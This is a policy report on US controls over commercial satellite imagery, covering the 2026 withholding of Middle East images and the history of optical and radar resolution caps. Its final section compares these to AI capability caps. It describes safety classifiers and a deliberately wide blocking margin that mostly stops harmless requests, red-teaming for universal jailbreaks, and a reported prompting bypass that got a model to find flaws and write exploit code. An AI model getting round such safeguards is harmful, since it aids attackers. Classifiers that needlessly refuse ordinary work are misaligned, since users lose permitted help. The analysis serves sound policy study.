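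The first delay came within days of the reports from Kuwait and the Gulf, but it doesn't show whether the motive was to avoid embarrassment or to keep information from Iran. A picture of a burning American command post would embarrass the Pentagon and also help Iran assess its attack, so an official with either motive would have wanted to delay it.

The later restrictions are more revealing. Iranian commanders do not need American satellite images to know which of their own buildings were destroyed. Images of Iran could show them how well their camouflage worked or reveal an American rescue party on the ground, but neither risk justifies hiding a month-old crater. The restrictions also covered Gaza and Lebanon, where, as Abdel-Ghani notes, American forces are not officially stationed. But Planet's stated aim included protecting allied personnel, and Israeli troops were operating in both places.

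In July the public got pictures of what the United States and Israel had hit, while pictures of much of the area Iran had attacked were still withheld. In 2001 the Pentagon had likewise released favourable pictures from the imagery of Afghanistan it had bought up. The choice in July could also have been innocent, because American troops were in the Gulf and not in Iran, so pictures of Iran were the safest to release. However, the same reasoning would have applied in April.

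The Pentagon restricted other sources of information too. According to an Atlantic article relayed by Lebanon24, it refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit Al Udeid air base in Qatar, where he wanted to see the damage before his committee considered money for repairs. By then the war had been at a standstill for months. Protecting troops seems a sufficient reason for the imagery delays in March. Avoiding scrutiny is at least as good an explanation for the withholding from April onwards, though this is inferred from circumstances, without the government's own account of its reasons.

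### What investigators lost

Early satellite pictures helped investigators conclude that the United States had probably carried out the strike on a school in Minab. Iran said that the strike killed 175 people, and the Pentagon at first disputed that American forces were responsible. Journalists could not reach the site, but Planet's pictures showed that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval compound where several buildings had been hit. Investigators had these pictures because the strike happened on the first day of the war, before any hold on imagery. In November the American military had still not published its own inquiry, according to Lebanon24.

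If the Minab school strike had happened on 10 March, Planet would have released its pictures around 24 March and withdrawn them on 4 April. It would have restored them in July at the earliest, if the school was near one of the reopened sites. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while people still dispute what happened. Without early pictures, he said, Minab could have become "a contested claim rather than a documented event".

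Some investigations continued with older, foreign or free imagery. By June, BBC Verify had used older Planet images and images from foreign suppliers to record damage at 51 Iranian military sites, about a quarter of the 197 bases that Janes estimates Iran has. News organisations bought sharp images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Reuters used free Copernicus images to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island, and the investigative group Bellingcat mapped damaged buildings with Copernicus radar data.

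These substitutes work best for large objects and for places an investigator already knows about. Buying individual pictures from Airbus is a reasonable way to check a reported strike, but searching a whole country for unreported strikes this way is expensive. Planet's daily archive was useful for such searches. Reporters told CJR about stories they had not been able to do, including some on damage to American equipment. Free images are also too coarse to show people. The Economist's Joseph Clark gave the example of crowds at aid distribution points in Gaza, which would appear only as blurred pixels.

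For Gaza and Lebanon, the main loss was detail about damage. Radar pictures from Copernicus can show that a building has probably collapsed, and the New York Times used Copernicus images to show the extent of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. But investigators need sharper pictures to identify the type of building or the weapon that hit it, which may decide whether they suspect a war crime. Aid organisations also use these sharper pictures to plan evacuations and judge what displaced people need. In 2023, the researcher Ollie Ballinger built a tool that tracked destruction in Gaza by combining European data with sharp American pictures, but the restrictions cut off the American pictures.

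In a New York Times opinion video published on 11 November, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs 2026), Ballinger argued that Washington is trying to hide the results of its strikes. Abdel-Ghani retold the video as if it were a news report, and the claim has since circulated as the newspaper's finding. The Times's news report in April gave Planet's account of the request, including the security grounds.

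The missing pictures also made forgery easier. Amir Farhand, whose Australian company Soar runs a platform for satellite maps, told the BBC that he had seen "a massive spike in fake satellite imagery during this conflict". With Planet's archive closed, journalists had one less way to check a suspicious picture against a genuine one from the same day.

### From a request to a contract term

The House Intelligence Committee formally asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the commercial imagery industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government, according to NEWSru.co.il. Supporters wanted to give the government more say over what those companies sell worldwide because they worried that Iran could use commercial images to target American forces.

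In July the committee had already approved a fiscal 2027 intelligence bill with a provision that would restrict government contractors from publicly releasing sensitive imagery that could affect national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The bill then went to the full House, as reported in JNS's *House panel advances intelligence bill requiring new Iran threat assessment*.

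A restriction on government contractors would avoid the gap that the 2020 rule left, because it would apply to companies that sell to the government, whatever tier their satellites are in. Planet and Vantor could escape it only by giving up their government contracts. It would be a much stronger power than shutter control, unless Congress also limited how large an area the government could restrict and for how long.

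Written rules could still help customers. Under the 2026 request, nobody outside the government and the companies knew the exact area, the test for releasing a picture or what would end the hold. A contract term could specify all three and give a company grounds to object when officials went beyond them. But it would bind only American suppliers and any foreign firms that wanted American government business. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

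## How foreign competitors and company pressure loosened the limits

Foreign competition can't fully explain why the United States loosened its limits on satellite image sales between 2000 and 2026, though companies and officials usually say it forced the change. In 2000 nobody outside the United States sold anything as sharp as Ikonos's 1 m images. In 2026 a customer who could not get American pictures of the Gulf could try Airbus or a Chinese company. Competition largely explains the changes to the radar limits, because foreign firms moved ahead and American rules followed years later. But the government relaxed its optical limits long before any foreign company caught up.

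### Who has to agree

A limit usually starts to weaken when a foreign company launches or announces a satellite that comes close to it. American companies then tell the Commerce Department that they are losing customers, or soon will. Commerce argues for a change, the Defense Department asks for more time, and after months or years the government loosens the limit.

Before 2020, under a 2006 rule reproduced in NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Systems*, Commerce issued the licences, but Defense and State determined which conditions national security and foreign policy required. Commerce could argue for a company but could not relax a security condition by itself, so DigitalGlobe's 2013 request went to the White House.

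The 2020 rule strengthened Commerce, which now judges whether a satellite has a foreign rival. It also made temporary conditions lapse unless Defense asks for them again. Previously, a restriction stayed in place if no one acted.

The companies' largest customer, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, also helped them by publishing a ranking of the world's commercial imaging satellites in 2021. American and Chinese systems each took first place in three of the nine categories. Bingen, Gauthier and Chang (2024), in *Gold Rush*, write that many policymakers had assumed American companies led in every area, and that the ranking reinforced the change in regulatory policy. Their own ranking of 11 categories gave China five first places and the United States four. They want the government to spend more on the industry, so they have a reason to stress the competition, but they base their rankings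 on published technical figures that others can check.

### Optical limits moved early

The table compares the sharpest black-and-white images on general sale with the American limit at the time. Where a foreign company sold images with smaller pixels than its satellite had measured, the table gives both pixel sizes.

| Year | Sharpest from an American company | Sharpest from anyone else | American limit |
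|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 m (Ikonos) | 1.5–2 m, Russia | 1 m, then 0.5 m from December |
| 2002 | 0.61 m (QuickBird) | 1.5–2 m, Russia and Israel | 0.5 m |
| 2006 | 0.61 m (QuickBird) | 0.7 m, Israel (EROS B) | 0.5 m |
| 2012 | 0.5 m (GeoEye-1 and others) | 0.7 m, sold as 0.5 m, France (Pléiades) | 0.5 m |
| 2015 | 0.31 m (WorldView-3) | 0.5 m, Japan (ASNARO); 0.55 m, sold as 0.4 m, South Korea (Kompsat-3A) | 0.25 m |
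| Late 2021 | 0.31 m (WorldView-3) | 0.30 m, France (Pléiades Neo) | No general limit |
| 2026 | About 0.3 m | 0.25 m, South Korea and China | No general limit |

American companies were first to each level of resolution down to 0.3 m, usually by several years. Ikonos reached orbit in September 1999, six and a half years before EROS B, which launched in April 2006 and is the earliest foreign optical satellite in Vedda's list of systems at 1 m or better. At half a metre, WorldView-1 launched in September 2007 and Pléiades about four years later, in December 2011. The lead was seven years if only ASNARO's unprocessed 0.5 m images count as a match. WorldView-3's 0.31 m images went on general sale around February 2015. Pléiades Neo followed nearly seven years later, entering service in November 2021 according to NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q4 2021* (2022).

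The limits were even further ahead of what foreign companies could offer. Washington allowed 1 m images in April 1994, 12 years before a foreign company could supply them (April 2006). It allowed half-metre images in December 2000, 11 years before a foreign company could (December 2011). It allowed 0.25 m images from about February 2015, ten years before the South Korean satellite SpaceEye-T launched in March 2025. SpaceEye-T has a resolution of 0.25 m, according to SI Imaging Services' *SpaceEye-T*.

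In 2023, Umbra's Joe Morrison said the government had long required a foreign company to sell a capability before American companies could offer the same, SpaceNews reported. That fairly describes the radar companies' experience, but for optical images the government did nearly the opposite.

American companies have since lost the lead in commercial optical resolution, but not because of a legal limit. In spring 2026 the American reseller Apollo Mapping listed its first 25 cm images, taken by two Chinese SuperView Neo-1 satellites (*25-cm SuperView Neo-1 + Second 50-cm 8-band SuperView Neo-3*, 2026). These images have about 54% more pixels than WorldView-3's for the same area. Together with four other satellites in the Chinese constellation, the two can collect 5.8 million square kilometres a day, according to Apollo Mapping's *Featured Product* (2026). The American start-up Albedo Space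 has had a licence since 2021 to sell 10 cm optical images, which would have nine times as many pixels as 30 cm images of the same area. Bingen and colleagues expected its first launch in 2025, but no 10 cm product appears to have reached general sale.

### Radar limits moved late

NOAA issued the first American licence for a commercial radar satellite in June 1998, to RDL Space of Culver City, California. The satellite, Radar1, would resolve 1 m, but the company needed a government waiver to sell images sharper than 5 m, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar-Imaging Company Sees Niche in Dark*. Charles Wooldridge, who coordinated licensing at NOAA, explained the concern by asking, "What if Saddam Hussein hires RDL?"

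Radar1 probably failed for reasons other than the 5 m limit. Canada's radar satellite, the main civilian one at the time, had a resolution of 8 m, so RDL could have sold the sharpest commercial radar images in the world within the limit. NOAA (2000) announced a settlement after an investigation connected with fraud at RDL, saying the Commerce Department could no longer be sure the firm would comply with its licence.

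Foreign companies moved ahead in June 2007, when Italy's first COSMO-SkyMed radar satellite and Germany's TerraSAR-X launched within days of each other, both with a resolution of 1 m. American companies could sell no radar images finer than 3 m, with a ninth as many pixels for the same area. NOAA loosened the limit a little over two years later, on 24 August 2009, when it licensed Northrop Grumman for a 1 m radar satellite. It hoped to give American industry a chance in a market that foreign firms dominated, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Approval for 1-Meter Commercial Radar Satellite*.

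Northrop never sold images from the satellite, which it called Trinidad and based on an Israeli design. The company told SpaceNews in October 2009 that it would not build and launch it without a firm government commitment. The government had paid about $500 million up front towards two optical satellites for GeoEye and DigitalGlobe. For radar, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was offering only to buy data, from up to four companies, for at most $85 million each over five years. Northrop had no satellite in orbit, so it could not bid as a supplier. Dennis Jones, an industry consultant, said foreign companies had "a couple years' head start" and worldwide sales networks.

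NOAA licensed another company, XpressSAR, in October 2015 for four satellites with a resolution finer than 1 m (SatNews, *XpressSAR’s Excellent X-Band Constellation’s Remote Sensing System Is Licensed By NOAA*, 2015). In March 2017 there was still no American competitor in commercial radar. Vedda blamed regulation, calling it an "insurmountable barrier to entry", but regulation doesn't fully explain the absence, because Northrop's 2009 licence allowed images as sharp as TerraSAR-X's. The German and Italian companies also had government funding, which Northrop lacked.

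Regulation became a bigger obstacle as foreign radar improved. By 2020 American companies had fallen well behind again.

| Period | American limit on radar | Best foreign radar on sale | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5 m | About 8 m, Canada | The American limit, though no satellite flew |
| 2007–09 | 3 m | 1 m, Germany and Italy | Foreign firms, with 9 times the pixels |
| Late 2009 | 1 m | 1 m, Germany and Italy | Level, but no American satellite |
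| Early 2020 | 0.5 m | 0.24 m | Foreign firms, with 4.3 times the pixels |
| July 2020 to July 2023 | 0.25 m, as a temporary condition | 0.24 m, then a finer Finnish product | Roughly level, then disputed |
| Since July 2023 | No limit on most radar | A Finnish product of 0.5 m by 0.05 m | Umbra, at 0.16 m |

By then, radar satellites had become small and cheap enough for new companies to plan fleets instead of one large satellite, as ICEYE did in Finland and Capella Space and Umbra did in the United States. Umbra got its NOAA licence in 2018. In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission allowed it to transmit across 1,200 MHz of radio spectrum, enough for 15 cm images, according to SatNews' *Umbra's SARsat Receives FCC License* (2021).

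The amount of spectrum matters because it determines how finely a radar can separate two objects at different distances:

resolution along the beam = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

Umbra's bandwidth of 1,200 MHz gives a resolution along the beam of 300,000,000 m/s ÷ (2 × 1,200,000,000 Hz) = 0.125 m. The beam reaches the ground at a slant, so if it arrives at 51° from vertical, that 0.125 m covers 0.16 m of ground. NOAA's tables put the X band, the usual band for sharp radar images, at 9.2 to 10.4 GHz, which is also 1,200 MHz wide. Umbra was therefore designing for nearly the sharpest radar image that the band allows. It had raised $32 million to do so while it could not legally sell such an image to the public.

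### August 2023

The new licensing system of 2020 began with a temporary cap on the resolution of radar images sold to anyone but the American government, because the Defense Department insisted on one. For Umbra the limit was 0.25 m. The cap was especially awkward for "complex data", the measurements from which a computer forms the radar image. Scientists and specialist analysts prefer these to the finished image. Todd Master of Umbra told Breaking Defense that the restriction had hurt both his company and the firms that wanted to analyse its data.

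The first set of temporary conditions expired on 19 July 2023, about three years after the rule took effect. On 7 August NOAA announced that it had removed 39 of them, including every current condition on X-band radar (Office of Space Commerce, *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*). Umbra released a 16 cm image the same day and credited NOAA's decision (Umbra, 2023). Customers could now buy images with about 2.4 times as much detail per unit area as the old cap had allowed.

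A few conditions stayed in force at the Secretary of Defense's request. NOAA also narrowed its restrictions on certain kinds of imaging to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. One per cent is about 5 million square kilometres, nearly eight times the area of Afghanistan, so the area still restricted could be small or very large, and NOAA did not publish a map of it.

Foreign competition played some part in the removal of the conditions, but they ended when they did because they had reached the rule's ordinary three-year limit. A foreign product happened to appear at nearly the same time. NOAA measures radar images by "information density", in bits per square metre, which combines resolution with how far the signal stands out from the noise. It gave ICEYE a figure of 23 at the end of 2021 and 115 in *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023), nearly twice that of the next best foreign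 system. NOAA based the higher figure on a company brochure that its staff consulted on 17 July, two days before the conditions expired.

The ICEYE product resolved 0.05 m in one direction but only 0.5 m in the other. A square metre contains 40 cells of that size:

1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05) = 40

A square metre contains 16 cells at the 0.25 m cap and 39 at Umbra's 0.16 m. ICEYE had matched Umbra by this count, although its figure is somewhat lower on the ground because the beam is slanted. But ICEYE's cells were ten times as long as they were wide, which makes them worse for recognising the shape of a vehicle. If the conditions had not expired that week, Umbra could have asked Commerce to count ICEYE's product as a substitute, and Defense could reasonably have objected.

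### What did the work

Foreign supply alone would have led the government to relax its radar rules sooner and its optical rules later, because foreign radar was ahead from 2007 while foreign optical companies trailed until late 2021. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted American optical suppliers more than American radar suppliers. It bought a large share of the optical companies' images and helped pay for their satellites. For radar, it had its own large military satellites and could buy commercial images from foreign companies, so a weak American radar industry mattered less to it. The 2006 rule encouraged companies to build systems "superior to any current or planned foreign commercial systems", but only the optical companies got the money and the permissions to do it.

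The effect of lobbying is hardest to separate from that of foreign competition, because companies lobbied by pointing to their foreign competitors. The best evidence of lobbying's own effect comes from the year between the draft rule of May 2019 and the final rule of May 2020, which dropped the draft's fixed radar limit. Foreign radar did not improve enough in those 12 months to explain the change, but the companies' objections do, together with the White House's 2018 order to loosen the rules. Breaking Defense described the period as "a year of interagency wrangling", so the Pentagon presumably did not give way easily. Still, the objections would have carried less weight without the 0.24 m foreign images.

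Cheaper satellites came before the looser rules and helped to cause them. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that backs technology useful to American intelligence agencies, invested in Capella in 2017, and Umbra had its licence a year later. ICEYE was meanwhile growing in Finland, where NOAA's rules did not apply to it. More companies could now afford to enter the market, and each new entrant had a reason to complain about the rules. NOAA issued roughly 25 licences in the 14 years to 2006 and well over 100 in the next 14, according to the preamble to the 2020 rule. Negotiating secret conditions for each satellite was workable only when there were few satellites.

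Bingen and colleagues credit regulation, private investment and government contracts for the rise of American radar, without weighing them against each other. In their 2024 ranking for X-band radar, Umbra and Capella took first and second place, ahead of ICEYE, with satellites launched in 2022 and 2023. The companies must have designed most of these satellites before the last conditions expired in 2023, so the 2020 reform, or the expectation of further reform, mattered more to their construction than the expiry did. Government contracts explain less, because the National Reconnaissance Office's largest ever commercial imagery deal, signed in 2022, was for optical images, and the office had not yet set up a comparable programme for radar.

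Looser rules were not enough by themselves. In the three years before the ranking, other American companies dropped plans for radar satellites even as the government lifted the limits. Chinese companies lead in long-wave infrared, which records heat, and in C-band radar, which covers large areas coarsely. Western governments collect much of this data with their own satellites and release it to the public, so private companies have few potential customers. The case for blaming regulation is stronger in short-wave infrared, where long-standing restrictions had put off many American companies and the leader in 2024 was still WorldView-3, launched ten years earlier.

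### The argument for waiting

Defence officials had two good reasons to keep the limits, though they have seldom argued for them in public. Foreign images may be harder to buy than one would expect from a list of foreign satellites, and even a temporary restriction gives the armed forces time to adapt.

In comparing foreign satellites, NOAA considered both the resolution of their images and whether customers could get them. India's Cartosat-3 takes black-and-white images at 0.25 m, finer than any other foreign satellite in NOAA's late 2021 table, but NOAA did not count it because access to the data was "very constrained". NOAA also excluded South Korea's Kompsat-3A from the mid-wave infrared category because nobody appeared to be selling those images. Yet in 2024 Bingen and colleagues ranked Kompsat-3A first in mid-wave infrared, in a ranking meant to cover only products on the commercial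 market. South Korea may have begun selling the images in between, or Bingen and colleagues may have counted a product that customers could not buy.

Other well-known counts have the same weakness. Vedda's list of foreign radar satellites includes Germany's SAR-Lupe fleet, which belongs to the German armed forces and does not supply the open market. The 250 foreign systems that NOAA cited in 2020 included planned satellites and satellites of every resolution. Such totals show that the technology was spreading, but very few of the satellites counted could supply a buyer with a 0.25 m radar image. This weakness would not have justified keeping the old 0.5 m radar cap, because sharper foreign images were on sale, but it is a good reason to check each claim about foreign competition before relaxing a limit.

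Commerce now makes that check for every licence, and the results have narrowed the government's powers. Tier 1, which is exempt from shutter control, grew from 57 of 88 licences at the end of 2021 to 74 of 97 by mid-2023. Over the same period Tier 2, where a halt would work best, shrank from ten licences to one. A bill in Congress, H.R. 1325, would make NOAA report publicly on its reasons for putting satellites in each tier, according to SatNews. Outsiders could then see whether officials had accepted weak evidence of foreign sales.

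The value of delay depends on how long a country's lead lasts. If the US government had kept the cap on optical images at 0.5 m until a foreign company sold 0.3 m ones, the public would have got 0.3 m images in late 2021 instead of early 2015. An army could do a lot in nearly seven years to hide equipment or change its routines. But American companies would have been unable to sell their sharpest images during those years, and foreign rivals would have had more reason to offer such images first.

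The 2020 rule treats delay as useful but limits it. Nobody outside the government knows how the Pentagon used its three years. Breaking Defense reported that the period ended without the department making a compelling case for keeping the restrictions. An unnamed Commerce official called this "a healthy process". The department may have adapted, or it may have decided to use its influence on the few conditions that the Secretary of Defense did renew.

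### Whether allies could have held a common limit

Other countries also control what their satellite companies sell, though none relied as heavily on a single resolution limit as the United States once did. Under Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007, a company must check each order for how detailed the images are, which area they show, how quickly the customer will get them and who the customer is. Sensitive orders need government permission. Canada's Remote Sensing Space Systems Act of 2005 lets the foreign and defence ministers interrupt a company's service, much like shutter control. France's Space Operations Act of 2008 requires companies to declare their activities and lets the state restrict those activities to protect defence and foreign policy. Japan's 2016 law licenses satellite operators, certifies those who handle the data and lets the prime minister temporarily ban the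 supply of images.

Unlike a resolution cap, the German approach can block a sale to a suspicious buyer without making the picture worse for a mapmaker. Bingen and colleagues recommend that NOAA move in this direction by dropping its remaining technical limits and regulating customers more directly. However, a hostile state can evade customer checks by buying through a respectable intermediary, whereas a resolution cap limits the detail available to every buyer.

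Allies have withheld images together before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, France refused to sell it SPOT images, which at 10 m resolution were sharp enough to show large troop movements. Conditions for the refusal were unusually good because the United Nations had imposed a trade embargo on Iraq, only a few countries sold satellite images, and the refusal applied to one customer in one war. A permanent limit on sales to everyone would have been much harder for France to accept, since it had built SPOT partly to sell its images.

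The dates of foreign launches give a rough idea of what an agreement among allies would have achieved. If Israel, France, Japan and South Korea had accepted the American limits but Russia and China had not, the agreement would have delayed foreign competition at 1 m by only about two months, since Russia's Resurs-DK1 launched in June 2006, soon after Israel's EROS B. At half a metre, the delay would have been about five years, from Pléiades in December 2011 to China's first SuperView satellites in December 2016. At 0.3 m, it would have been about a year, because SuperView Neo-1 launched in 2022. At 0.25 m, Chinese images appeared on an American reseller's list about a year after SpaceEye-T's launch.

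A radar agreement might have worked much better. The X-band suppliers that NOAA listed in mid-2023 were in Finland, Germany, Spain and Italy, all members of the European Union and NATO. The best Chinese radar on the list used another band and had an information density of 8.39 bits per square metre, about a fourteenth of ICEYE's. Bingen and colleagues warn that Chinese technical data are hard to verify, so the real gap may have been smaller. Even so, a few friendly governments could probably have kept very sharp radar images off the market for some years.

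Germany, Italy and Finland led the commercial radar market and had little reason to accept a common cap, which would have meant giving up sales mainly to protect American forces. In 1994 Clinton had directed the State Department to explore mutual limits with foreign suppliers, and in 2000 Canada signed an agreement with the United States on controlling commercial satellites. But by 2020 the United States had chosen to compete with its allies' radar companies, which made it harder to ask those allies for restraint.

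### Governments that buy their own satellites

A growing number of governments want satellites that they alone control. Poland has bought two satellites of the Pléiades Neo type from France, and later ordered radar satellites from ICEYE. SI Imaging Services offers governments private tasking of SpaceEye-T as a service, which it advertises as giving them "operational independence". In September 2026 Germany's interior ministry hired Planet's German subsidiary to provide dedicated satellites and store the data on European computers, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026). Planet says Germany is the first civil government to buy this service from it.

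Other countries' wish for independence is well documented, but there are fewer documented cases of them fearing American control over images. Vedda argued in 2017 that strict American export controls had led many countries to invest in technology that would free them from American suppliers, though he was writing more about satellites and parts than images. Since 1999 American law had treated nearly all satellite exports as munitions, on the assumption that no one else could make equivalent ones. Bingen and colleagues say that allied governments buy commercial satellites to speed up their own national programmes, a motive they could have without any quarrel with Washington.

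The clearest evidence that American control worried buyers is from March 2025, when the European Union began considering its own military imaging network days after Washington suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images. Poland made its French purchase before the suspension, so the suspension cannot explain it. The German contract is mixed evidence. Storing data in Europe would reduce one kind of dependence on the United States, but a ministry that mainly feared American interference would be very unlikely to have chosen a company that had withheld images of most of the Middle East at Washington's request five months earlier.

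These purchases weaken any limit on commercial sales, since a government with its own 0.25 m satellite does not need to buy 0.25 m images. They may also leave American companies under tighter restrictions than the spread of the technology would justify, because a satellite used by one ministry, with no public sales, does not count as foreign availability, whatever its resolution.

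## What an equivalent cap on public AI models would consist of

GeoEye sold one satellite's images in two versions, a sharp one for the American government and a coarser one for almost everybody else. In 2026 AI companies began to sell their strongest models in a similar way, with a capability cap on the public version and a more capable version for selected users. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests for help with breaking into computers, while selected testers get more help. Anthropic offers one model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1.

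*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the review of new AI models with export controls on encryption and computer hardware, which used published thresholds such as encryption key length. The comparison with satellite licensing is this report's inference from the two sets of rules, not De Mooy's. An imaging company and an AI company can both cut off a service that customers are using, whereas a company cannot recall encryption software it has already shipped.

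### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and answer. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cyber task, it blocks Fable from answering and passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer still gets an answer, just as GeoEye's customers still got a picture.

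Anthropic chose where to set this limit. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which both attackers and defenders make. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic made much larger than in any earlier release. With this margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material.

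The margin mostly blocks ordinary users because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 from ordinary users. Widening the margin until it blocks 2% of ordinary requests would stop another 10,000 of them and at most one more request from an attacker.

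Mythos customers needed an invitation to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These companies make much of the software that an attacker would target, so early access lets them find and repair flaws first. The temporary conditions on Tier 3 satellites also provide time to respond to risks, but they follow a published procedure with a time limit. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access to frontier models by August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

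Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of harmful cyber abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for this. De Mooy writes that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

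Anthropic loosened the limit on 1 September, twelve weeks after the first release. Users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and some would see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These figures do not measure how much more an attacker can now do, because a more accurate classifier could interrupt ordinary users less often and still stop the same attacks. By contrast, when the government relaxed the half-metre cap on satellite images, anyone could work out exactly how much more detail the public would get.

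### Why Fable 5 went offline in June

The American government forced the suspension. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

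Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the one piece of exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If this is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

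Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the order in Congress, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). The government can reasonably argue that a bypass matters even when the first thing it produces is harmless, since the next user might get something worse. Anthropic replies that this technique reached only the safety margin. The evaluation Kessler mentioned would help settle the matter, but the public has not seen it.

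Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos again (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day. Axios reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

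The government therefore let the more dangerous version return first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of customers more than the filters on the public version.

### The satellite controls and their counterparts

| Satellite control | Nearest AI counterpart in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before operating | Voluntary government review before release | No statute behind it, and unpublished terms |
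| Resolution cap | Refusals and classifiers in the public version | The company sets the limit, and users can sometimes get past it |
| Full resolution for approved customers | Mythos for Glasswing members, more of Astra for selected testers | Many approved users are private companies |
| Foreign availability and tiers | Checking what other models can already do | No known rule makes officials check |
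| Limited-operations directive | The export-control order of 12 June | It depends on who the user is, not on what the user asks for |
| Exclusive purchase | No clear case | A buyer would have to replace sales to the public |
| Voluntary withholding | OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 | It lasted about two weeks |

The closest equivalent to a licence is in the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Companies may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI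 Models*.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished its AI framework in August but kept it secret, and had still not published it in mid-October. This approach is closer to the 2006 satellite rule, under which officials judged each satellite's danger in private, than to the 2020 rule.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies nevertheless now face licensing, since they saw what happened to Anthropic. The argument is persuasive about the burden, but satellite licensing also protects applicants through a deadline, narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal. AI companies have no published equivalent of any of these protections. De Mooy proposes one of them, a rule that a company may release its model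 when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

Anthropic has proposed something like a foreign-availability test as part of a scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
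- how easily other people could find the technique

The first criterion is close to the test that decides a satellite's tier. If Commerce had applied it to the Amazon report and confirmed Anthropic's tests, it would have treated the exposed ability as Tier 1, where no one can order a halt. But officials could also have compared whole models instead of single tasks. Two models that find the same bug may differ greatly in their ability to carry out a long and difficult attack, so a customer would not accept one in place of the other. By that comparison, Mythos belonged in Tier 2 or 3 in June. A rule for AI would have to specify which comparison counts, because the choice determines whether the government has any power over the release.

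The order of 12 June also had a much broader effect than a limited-operations directive, which should cover the smallest area for the shortest period. The letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice" and ended service to hundreds of millions of people. Unlike a satellite company, which knows where its camera is pointing, Anthropic didn't know who was typing. The AI counterpart of a small area is probably a narrow type of request. Commerce could have told Anthropic to block the reported technique, which the company eventually did anyway, though building the classifier took time.

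Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A halt to satellite photography involves at least two departments, since Defense or State decides and Commerce can object.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June because the government had asked for a limited release. According to the Center for American Progress, chief executive Sam Altman introduced the arrangement as "bad news", and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models (2026)*, that the administration was starting to dictate which organisations got the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases.

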